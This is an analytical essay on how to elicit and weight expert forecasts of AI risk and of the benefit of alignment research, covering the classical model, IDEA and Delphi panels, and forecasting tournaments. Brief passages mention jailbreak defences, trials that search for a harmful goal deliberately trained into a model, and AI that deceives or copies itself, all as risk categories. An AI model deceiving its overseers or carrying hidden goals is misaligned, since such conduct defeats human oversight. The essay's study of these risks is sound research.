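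Cooke and colleagues scrambled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. If the differences between experts were due to luck, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the scrambled averages in about two or three studies. It did so in 20. Across all the studies, they put the probability that luck alone would produce results this extreme at about 3 in a trillion. They also estimated that luck might be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

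This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at judging their own uncertainty on seed questions. Cooke and colleagues argue that rejecting the random expert hypothesis also means rejecting equal weights, but that doesn't follow, because ten questions may measure real differences in skill too poorly to improve on a plain average. The test with held-back questions is more relevant to the choice of weights, and its results were more mixed.

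### Few questions and unstable weights

Critics of the classical model can point out that ten seed questions, the usual number, are very few. With ten questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should average half a true value in each outer interval. Any single study must have a whole number there, so even the best achievable score is about 0.83. Cooke accepts that ten questions reveal only gross differences between experts, but he replies that panels usually contain such differences and that more questions would exhaust the experts.

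The calibration score can tell good experts from bad ones, but it can't reliably rank the good ones. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance, so such an expert who answers many questions is about equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1. If two such experts answer separate sets of seed questions, there is a 50% chance that one scores at least twice as high as the other and a 10% chance that one scores at least ten times as high. Adding more questions does not remove this randomness.

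The optimised cut-off can make the weights even less stable. Cooke and colleagues describe a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When they calculated the weights from different sets of 13 questions, eight experts received weight with at least one set. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which three questions they left out. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their tests support the method in general but not the particular weights in any one study.

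One expert received all the weight in 15 of the 33 studies in the earlier review when the analysts used optimised global weights. Cooke replies that the method doesn't reject the other experts, because a smaller group already captures what they have to contribute. This may be true when the good experts broadly agree. But if two well-calibrated experts on AI put the benefit of a programme at 3% and 19%, dropping either one loses information the funder should have. A fixed low cut-off that keeps several experts seems preferable for an AI panel. The analyst should also repeat the calculation, leaving out each expert and each seed question in turn.

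### Questions that go wrong together

The calibration score also treats the seed questions as independent. An expert might base ten forecasts on a single belief about how fast AI is advancing. If progress is surprisingly fast, all ten true values could land above the expert's 95% quantiles. The expert may have been right to think there was only a 5% chance of this, but would get a calibration score of less than one in a trillion.

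Cooke answers that independence is something the decision-maker wants from an expert, not an assumption about how the expert thinks. A decision-maker needs experts whose ranges are right from the start, without having to learn from a run of mistakes. That is reasonable, but if one unlucky guess makes an expert miss ten seed questions, those misses are still not ten separate pieces of evidence. The analyst can reduce this problem by choosing seed questions that depend on different things.

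### Disputed and outside tests

Some early tests of the classical model removed one seed question at a time and checked how well the weights from the remaining questions predicted it. Colson and Cooke explain that this method is biased against performance weights, because removing a question an expert did badly on improves that expert's record and so gives them extra weight on the question they got wrong.

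*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reviews several attempts at such validation and finds many other pitfalls. Cooke later reported that the scores in a critical paper by Lin and Cheng were very different from the published scores for the same studies. But correcting errors hasn't always helped his method. In a test by Flandoli and colleagues on a panel about Vesuvius, performance weights beat equal weights by 0.377 to 0.365. Cooke compared this with results from properly checked software, in which equal weights won by 0.380 to 0.231.

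Because Cooke co-wrote most of the studies that favour performance weights, tests by other researchers are especially useful. One such test, *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* by Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, used forecasts from 58 people about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. The participants worked in eight groups, and all answered the same 13 questions. They followed the *IDEA protocol*, in which experts investigate a question, discuss their first estimates and then estimate again privately before the analyst aggregates the results.

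| Median result over the eight groups | Equal weights | Optimised global weights | Optimised item weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Combined score | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Performance weighting did not change the median calibration score, but the optimised weights gave narrower ranges. In some groups, the best estimates from the optimised weights were further from the truth than those of the median participant. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can help, but nobody can guarantee it in advance.

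The result is less encouraging than it looks, because Hemming and colleagues tested the weights on the same 13 questions they had used to calculate them, which should have given performance weights an advantage. But other conditions were not ideal for the classical model. The researchers had to convert the forecasts into the required quantiles, and the scoring worked badly for two questions whose answers were zero. The participants had also discussed their estimates first, which may have left less for the weights to correct.

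The study also shows that one answer can change a calibration score substantially. With 13 questions, the highest possible score was 0.93, and one additional true value outside the ranges reduced it to 0.53. Hemming and colleagues still think seed questions are useful, even if the analyst ends up using equal weights, because the answers provide evidence that the chosen combination works. A panel on AI risk could do the same by publishing both the equally weighted and performance-weighted estimates and showing how each weighting did on the seed questions.

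Colson and Cooke consider the method best suited to quantities that scientists could measure in principle but can't in practice, such as the toxicity of a new chemical in humans. They consider expert judgement inappropriate for a field without relevant expertise and related measurements, and cite the view that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. The effect of more alignment research depends partly on how AI companies and governments respond to it, so the weights are useful only to the extent that the seed questions test how well experts predict such responses.

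## Whether AI experts can be tested on questions with known answers

Performance weights make sense only if experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on the target question. For an AI panel, the target question is how much extra preparation would change the probability of an event that nobody has observed. An expert can know a great deal about AI without knowing the answer.

Psychologists who study forecasting have raised this objection against the classical model in general. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes the dispute. Bolger and Rowe argue that seed questions mostly measure skill at expressing uncertainty, so a modest person who knows little can outscore a specialist who is closer to the truth but overconfident. Cooke replies that the weights are supposed to reward calibration, and that he sees no reason to doubt that calibration on the seed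 questions carries over to the target. After 25 years, neither side had evidence that could persuade the other.

If half the true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges on questions with known answers, their range for the effect of an alignment programme is probably too narrow as well. But an expert who gives excellent ranges for AI systems' test scores may still have no idea what twice as many researchers would achieve.

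### Seed questions at different distances from the target

Scores on capability tests are the easiest source of seed questions, because new results appear every few months and the answer is a number. An expert's answers to these questions mainly show whether they understand how fast AI is improving. That matters for a research programme, which has less time to work if dangerous systems arrive early, but it doesn't show whether the research would help.

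Counts of AI incidents are a little closer to the target because they concern harm. But they rise when more people use AI or journalists take more interest, so an expert could forecast the count well by following the news.

For evidence about how well experts judge safety measures, the analyst needs questions about measures whose effects somebody has estimated. A trial of a safeguard on an AI model involves the right technology, but it is small and short. Past safety rules in other industries worked on a large scale and had to cope with how companies responded, but the hazards were much better understood. Since each kind of question is missing something, a panel should use several. Here are five examples:

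- **Capability:** "What is the longest 80% time horizon that METR will have reported for any AI model by 30 June 2027?" METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and the 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes four times out of five. METR's published results settle the question. It tests expectations about the pace of AI.
- **Incidents:** "How many incidents dated January to March 2027 will the AI Incident Database list on 30 June 2027?" The database itself, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, settles the question. It tests whether the expert knows how often things go wrong now.
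- **A safeguard:** "A team made the same 500 attempts to get prohibited help from a model, with and without an extra filter on its answers. By what percentage did the filter reduce the number of successful attempts?" The team gives the analyst its unpublished results before the workshop. This tests whether the expert can estimate a relative reduction for one narrow measure.
- **Extra effort:** "Forty teams searched for a harmful goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Half the teams had one week and half had two. By what percentage did the second week reduce the share of teams that missed the goal?" The funder would probably have to commission this trial, and its results settle the question. It tests what the expert expects from a doubling of effort.
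- **Past rules:** "California's workplace-safety regulator chose some firms for inspection at random. By what percentage did an inspection change a firm's injury rate in the following years?" A study that Levine, Toffel and Johnson published in *Science* in 2012 settles the question. It tests how well the expert judges companies' responses to oversight.

The question about inspections works only if the experts can't look up the answer, and the analyst should replace it if anyone on the panel knows the study. The question about the filter has a similar weakness, because an expert who works for an AI company may have seen the results. The result of the trial with forty teams depends partly on luck, so the experts' ranges for it should be wider than their ranges for the true effect of a second week.

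A real panel would need at least ten questions, with more about safety measures than about test scores. Some of the measures should have failed or backfired, because otherwise experts could score well by assuming that safety measures work. It would also help to score an imaginary expert who always gives a narrow range around 0%. If the real experts don't score better than the imaginary one, the funder has little reason to trust their estimates of what a new programme would do.

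### What the 2022 tournament found

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly to learn whose longer-range forecasts deserve more weight. It acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to extend track records to long-range questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to find out whether people who make accurate short-term forecasts tend to hold particular views about long-term risk. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The median AI expert gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 3%, and the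 median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

By 2025, the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to the AI results that actually happened:

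| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. An analyst who used only these four questions would therefore give more weight to the experts, who also thought AI was more dangerous.

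On the climate questions, by contrast, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields, the superforecasters expected slower technological progress than the specialists did, which made their forecasts worse for AI and better for climate technology. Their poor results on AI may therefore reflect general caution about new technology as much as ignorance of AI. An analyst who tests experts only on AI capabilities could mistake general optimism about technological progress for expertise.

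Across all questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters did not beat a formula that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but not that it beat the trend formula.

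The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, including the risk from AI. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate forecasters did not systematically give higher or lower estimates. The comparison did not cover estimates of how much any programme would reduce the risk.

Weighting participants by their accuracy so far would therefore probably not have settled the disagreement about baseline risk. The result is weaker evidence that skill doesn't carry over at all, because many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions may not have separated good forecasters from ordinary ones, and a poor measure of skill will correlate weakly with everything. The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to repeat the comparison when more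 questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### Experts who keep underestimating AI

Outside the tournament, forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, recalls that the 2022 results on MATH and MMLU fell far into the upper tail of the distributions from forecasters he had commissioned. He and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

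More recent forecasts show a similar pattern. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert appears to be "substantially underestimating" progress.

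A reader of that report pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 was clearly better than any of them, but the test is a poor seed question because each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, which makes the score depend more on luck than it would on a longer test.

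In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR reported a result of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left. The superforecasters were now less cautious than the experts about when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, expecting it by 2028, while the median expert said 2030.

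These errors could affect an estimate of what a programme would achieve. Suppose an expert thinks that new alignment researchers need three years of training before they are useful, and that dangerous AI is eight years away. The expert would then expect each researcher to do five years of useful work. If dangerous AI is actually four years away, each will do only one, so the expert could greatly overestimate the benefit even while being right about everything else.

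Some evidence from AI forecasters also suggests that skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones ("if this happens, how likely is that?"). According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which they seemed not to fully understand. Human experts may not share this problem, but a panel's seed questions should include some conditional ones to check.

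### Using the scores without trusting them completely

An analyst doesn't have to choose between performance weights and equal weights. Take the version of the earlier example in which six of the 20 true values fell outside Expert A's ranges. Performance weights gave A 14% of the weight and put the mean reduction from doubling the number of alignment researchers at 7%. Equal weights put it at 13%. If the analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the performance weights are the right ones for this question, and would otherwise use equal weights, the mean is

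$$0.3 \times 7\% + 0.7 \times 13\% \approx 11\%$$

and A gets about 39% of the weight. With a baseline risk of 20%, the absolute reduction is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 under performance weights and 2.6 under equal weights.

The 30% is a guess, but it is easier to discuss than a decision to adopt one set of weights outright. The percentage should be higher if the seed questions include several trials of AI safeguards than if they are all about test scores, in which case equal weights would be reasonable.

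### Near-term questions that should change long-term estimates

A capability score is useful to a funder only if it changes what an expert believes about the risk or the programme. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for near-term questions whose answers would change experts' beliefs. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each person estimated the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, then named events that would greatly change this estimate. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases conditional on an earlier event.

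The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. For each question, eight superforecasters estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the extinction risk if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these forecasts to calculate each question's *value of information*, which is high when the answer is expected to change the forecaster's estimate of the risk a lot.

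Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%. A warning sign with a 20% chance of occurring would raise it to 30%, and its absence would lower it to 5%. The expected size of the change is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points. A more dramatic event would raise the risk to 50% but has only a 1% chance of happening. Its absence would lower the risk to about 9.6%, so the expected change is only 0.8 points. (The study used a more complicated measure, but the principle is the same.)

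McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular questions. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative. The best of the 13 was about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and people would respond ineffectively. It achieved only 6.3% of the maximum possible value of information, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

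The superforecasters expected to learn most from questions about concrete harm. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems would deprive many people in some country of basic freedoms, for example by keeping at least 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election. The interviewed experts also cared about harm, but put more emphasis on whether anyone had managed to align advanced AI. This difference is hard to interpret, because the experts in the study were all very worried about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical. The forecasters also predicted, often very quickly, how their own minds would change, and those predictions may be wrong.

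A panel on preparation should instead ask its experts what would change their estimate of the relative reduction. Suppose Expert A expects a mean reduction of 20% from doubling the number of alignment researchers. A gives a 40% chance that the trial with forty teams will show a large benefit from the second week. If it does, A's estimate would rise to 26%, and otherwise it would fall to 16%. The weighted average, 0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 16, is 20%, which matches A's current estimate, as it should. A year later the analyst can see whether A's estimate has moved as predicted. If the trial shows a large benefit and A stays at 20%, the estimate must depend on something else, and the analyst can ask what.

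METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey with a similar form. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict how fast AI would advance and how it would affect society, given several hypothetical results from tests of AI's ability to do AI research. If one of those results occurs, some of the questions that were conditional on it could become seed questions.

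### The argument that nobody can validate these probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on any published estimate of extinction risk from AI. They think a forecaster can justify a probability with records of similar events, a reliable model, or a history of accurate forecasts. Astronomers, for example, can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth from physics and the records of thousands of small impacts. There are no comparable records or physical laws for estimating extinction risk from AI.

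Narayanan and Kapoor think the remaining option, the forecaster's own record, can't help either. If someone who was good at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we would not believe it, because the two subjects are too different.

They add that you can't tell from a forecasting record whether someone exaggerates very small risks. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Suppose they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. We would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes.

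That number is so large mostly because the two imaginary forecasters predict different events, and one set may by chance be easier to predict. If they predicted the same events, as experts on a panel do, roughly 100,000 events would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. The exaggeration is therefore detectable in principle, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right in practice, since no panel will answer a thousand questions about rare events.

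They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards, because the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens. They say an uncertain forecaster will choose the high end of the range. But a high estimate can be correct regardless of the penalty, since someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report the average, about 0.5%.

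The difficulty with tiny probabilities matters much less when experts estimate a relative reduction. They might reasonably say that a programme would remove 5% or 50% of the risk, and a modest number of trials can show whether someone's estimates of such effects are usually far too high. But the absolute reduction is the relative reduction multiplied by the baseline risk, so exaggerating the baseline exaggerates the absolute reduction by the same factor.

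The lack of similar events is also a smaller problem for estimates of a relative reduction in risk than for estimates of the baseline, because researchers have measured the effects of many safety measures. None closely resembles a doubling of alignment research, but they are more informative than no precedent at all. However, a relative reduction is even harder to check directly than a baseline, because nobody will see what would have happened with a different amount of research.

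### What experts can know about safety

Rae and Alexander reach a more qualified conclusion about the risk of major accidents. They think it plausible that expert judgement deserves special weight, but only for "well understood local causal mechanisms". For example, an engineer can calculate whether a bridge will carry a load. People develop expertise when they get clear feedback on their judgements, which those who estimate the risk of rare accidents seldom get. Rae and Alexander find that when experts predict something nobody yet knows, they tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate.

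They contrast predicting how a given rate of carbon emissions will affect the temperature with predicting how countries will respond to climate change. Estimating what alignment research would achieve requires both kinds of prediction. A researcher may know from experience how often a monitoring system catches a misbehaving model. But the same researcher may be no better than anyone else at predicting whether companies would use the system if it made their products slower, because that depends on business and politics.

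This objection applies to the relative reduction at least as much as to the baseline, because a programme reduces risk only through what people do with its results. One response is to have alignment researchers judge the technical steps and people who study companies and governments judge the rest. Rae and Alexander warn that splitting up a problem has mixed results and can waste specialists' knowledge of how its parts fit together, so the specialists should help choose the steps before anyone assigns numbers to them.

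The best reply to both objections is that somebody still has to decide. A government that rejects a slowdown because nobody can justify a number is acting as if the benefit were too small to outweigh the harms, and it can't justify that estimate either. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a serious argument about laws, but it is much weaker when a foundation is deciding how to spend its own money, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers.

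They insist that a government must be able to explain the basis for a costly policy to the public. A panel's average of 11% would not meet that standard on its own. The experts' reasons would come closer, especially if the panel also published how well each expert had predicted the effects of other safety measures.

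## What panels have said about AI risk with and without mitigation

Saeri and colleagues, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to end in catastrophe. The experts answered once assuming nobody takes new precautions and once assuming companies and governments take sensible ones. The team used the Delphi method instead of SHELF or the classical model. Some researchers who build numerical models of AI risk have adopted the IDEA protocol, a modified version of Delphi. In both Delphi and IDEA, the experts give their final answers privately and the analyst combines them with a formula, so the group never has to agree on a probability distribution.

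### Answering in rounds

In a Delphi study, a coordinator collects the experts' answers and reasons, shows everyone the spread of answers without names, and lets people revise. The process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one, and an expert can back down without embarrassment. The rounds also help remove disagreements that arise only because people read a definition differently.

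Showing experts the spread of estimates has a drawback, though. Suppose four experts think a programme would remove 2%, 5%, 8% and 40% of the risk, and the fourth lowers their estimate to 15% in the second round. That expert may have found the others' arguments convincing, or may have disliked being the outlier. The coordinator can't tell which unless the expert explains the change.

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts give private estimates before and after a group discussion. A facilitator shows the group all the first estimates, and the experts compare their evidence and how they understood the question. The analyst then combines the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

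Many IDEA studies ask experts for the lowest plausible value of each quantity, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies within the range. Suppose an expert thinks a programme would remove between −5% and 30% of the risk, with a best guess of 10%, and is 70% sure of the range. Other experts may be more or less sure of theirs, so the analyst rescales every range to the same level of confidence. Rescaling this one to 90% multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 90/70, giving a range of about −9% to 36%. The expert never stated those limits, so it is worth reading them back to the expert.

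Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many turtles would be found stranded. They randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups. The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than individuals' estimates, and discussion improved them further, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. Hemming and colleagues could measure this because monitoring programmes later supplied the answers. A panel on AI won't get such answers, but it can still benefit from discussion that clears up misunderstandings of the questions.

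### The MIT-led panel

The experts on the MIT-led panel first answered in September 2025. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who gave 30 points to "substantial", 50 to "severe" and 20 to "catastrophic" was estimating a 20% chance of catastrophe from that risk by September 2030.

They did this for two scenarios. Under *business as usual*, organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new precautions specific to AI. Under *pragmatic mitigations*, they make practical, cost-effective efforts to address the risks. In October and November the experts saw histograms of the answers and one another's comments, and could revise their own answers. The form already contained their earlier answers, so experts who reconsidered and kept them would be indistinguishable from those who had lost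 patience. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can interpret. The panel's mean probabilities of catastrophe for five of the risks were:

| Risk | Raters | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
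| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% | 47% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can deceive people, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers release unsafe systems. Saeri and colleagues report that the figure for misalignment fell by 8 percentage points to 9%, so it started at about 17%. The relative reductions are calculated from rounded figures and could be off by about three percentage points.

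The experts therefore thought that sensible precautions would remove very roughly half the risk in each of these areas. Even with those precautions, they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10%, at 12% and 11%.

The falls were statistically significant for all 24 risks, but their size is more informative. Significance is unsurprising because the same people rated both scenarios, and someone who has just put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% is unlikely to raise it when told that everyone is now making sensible efforts.

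The larger falls were mostly in risks that were already rated high. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find these risks easier to reduce, that mitigations may already be under way, or that a high figure may have more room to fall. They say their design can't separate these explanations. But the estimate for competitive dynamics started lower than the one for power centralisation and fell further, by about 10 points against 7, so room to fall can't be the whole explanation.

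The experts' comments suggest another reason. One thought there were "very easy things" that developers could do to make the race less intense, such as forming a jointly owned insurance company and using it to police one another. Another thought power centralisation was especially hard to reduce because the companies that build AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits. But different experts rated the two risks, and the averages are imprecise. Under business as usual, the 95% confidence intervals are 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation.

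### Mitigations that nobody defined

Saeri and colleagues did not tell the experts what the pragmatic mitigations were. They deliberately kept the description short because they feared that a detail such as a percentage of GDP would anchor responses on a number that meant little even to experts. They accept that the experts may have imagined different policies.

The experts' comments show how much the mitigations they had in mind could differ. An expert on misalignment expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress and forcing companies to adopt basic internal security. An expert on dangerous capabilities imagined controls on computing power, compulsory tests before release and incident reporting. These measures differ greatly in cost and in how likely governments are to adopt them. If experts rating the same risk differed this much, their average would not estimate the effect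 of any particular programme.

The business-as-usual baseline excludes all new precautions, including those that people will take anyway, so some of the fall from 21.5% to 12% may be due to precautions that need no extra funding. "Unimpeded" development in the Harvard survey poses the same problem for a funder.

The threshold for a catastrophe combines deaths, money and intangible harm. After a pilot test, the team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. One expert thought that even with pragmatic mitigations, it would be hard to keep the losses from biased AI below $20 billion a year. Over five years that adds up to $100 billion, which an expert could count as a catastrophe even though no single disaster had occurred. For an expert who looked at one year at a time, $20 billion would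 fall into a gap in the scale, since "severe" stops at $10 billion.

Averages can also hide disagreement among experts. Saeri and colleagues say their panel disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, but they report only the mean estimates. A decision-maker would also want to see how the relative reduction varied between experts.

One expert on discrimination did give such figures in a comment. This person put the chance of substantial harm at 70% and of severe harm at 30% under business as usual, and at 60% and 20% with pragmatic mitigations. The business-as-usual forecast leaves no probability for catastrophe, so it would contribute nothing to the panel's estimate of how much mitigations reduce catastrophic risk, even though the expert thought they would do some good.

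Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts are not forecasters with good records, that those who volunteered may be more worried than their colleagues, and that having experts rate only their own field may increase this bias. However, specialists did not rank their own subject higher in the case of overreliance on AI. It came eighth when all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth when only those who knew the subject rated its severity. The severity scale may have missed what concerned people about overreliance.

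### Why the risks can't be added up

The panel's figures can't show how much the mitigations would reduce the chance of at least one AI catastrophe, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask how the 24 risks overlap.

Suppose each risk has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and mitigations halve it to 5%. If the risks always strike together, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 10% to 5%, a relative reduction of 50%. If they are independent, it falls from

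$$1 - 0.9^{24} \approx 92\% \quad \text{to} \quad 1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 71\%$$

which is a relative reduction of only 23%. The real risks surely overlap a good deal, since a race between developers could lead to the release of a misaligned system that then carries out cyberattacks. The same catastrophe would count under three headings.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's web page, concludes that significantly more action is needed, because most frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. The panel's answers support doing more, if one trusts them. But the experts did not judge which measures would work or what they would cost, so a funder can't use the answers to decide what to pay for. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study on this.

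### Safeguards against an AI-enabled epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel on biological risk a much more specific set of measures to judge. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a scenario in which AI has enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. In that scenario, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 1.25%.

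The experts next assumed that AI companies protect their models against *jailbreaks* (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), and that the law requires sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The median fell by 0.85 percentage points, or 68%, to 0.4%. The study's higher figure of 1.5% is for other capabilities, such as solving virology problems as well as a top team, so subtracting 0.4% from it would exaggerate the benefit.

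The safeguards look even better when measured against only the risk that AI adds. The median forecast without any assumption about AI was 0.3%, so the new capability adds 0.95 points, and the safeguards remove 0.85 of them, or about nine tenths. For a government deciding whether to require the safeguards, the reduction of 0.85 points matters more than the fraction, because it can be compared with the cost.

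Even this benefit arises only if AI gives that much help to non-experts, so a government that has to decide beforehand should multiply the 0.85 points by the probability that it will. If the government puts that probability at 10%, the expected reduction is about 0.09 points, plus whatever the safeguards achieve against less capable models. The 0.4% figure assumes both measures are in place, so it doesn't show what screening would achieve alone.

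### How the biological forecasts held up

The experts thought AI would probably not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that models had already done so. According to the experts' conditional forecasts, the risk should then have risen to about 1.5%.

For its study of the laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute later questioned 77 superforecasters and specialists, after AI had passed the virology test. Their median forecast for an outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, although their definition also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. This panel was made up of different people, and some may not have known about the test result. Alternatively, the earlier experts may have overestimated how much a written test would tell them about the danger.

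The trial supports the second explanation. Novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks that resemble steps in building a virus. The median forecaster expected 12% of those with only the internet to succeed and 27% of those who also had language models. The actual rates were 6.6% without the models and 5.2% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Models that did very well on the written test gave novices no measurable help in the laboratory.

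Among the 65 people who answered again after learning this, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Virologists had overestimated the novices the most and superforecasters had overestimated them the least, but the groups were too small to support firm conclusions about these differences.

The two panels agreed more closely when they assumed that people could complete practical tasks. When the later panel assumed that half the novices completed the tasks, its median risk estimate rose to 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the earlier panel gave when it assumed that half of non-experts could make influenza. The tasks were different, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that researchers studying safeguards should ask about what people manage to do with AI, since AI can reach a test score years before the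 danger that the score is supposed to signal.

Individual researchers have also made such estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray, Barrett and colleagues, cites estimates by Luca Righetti, alone and with Halstead, of how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if AI helped a given share of science students make a dangerous virus. These are not fully independent of the panel's estimates, because Righetti also co-wrote *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

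### Slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026 the institute asked its regular panel about larger catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
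| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

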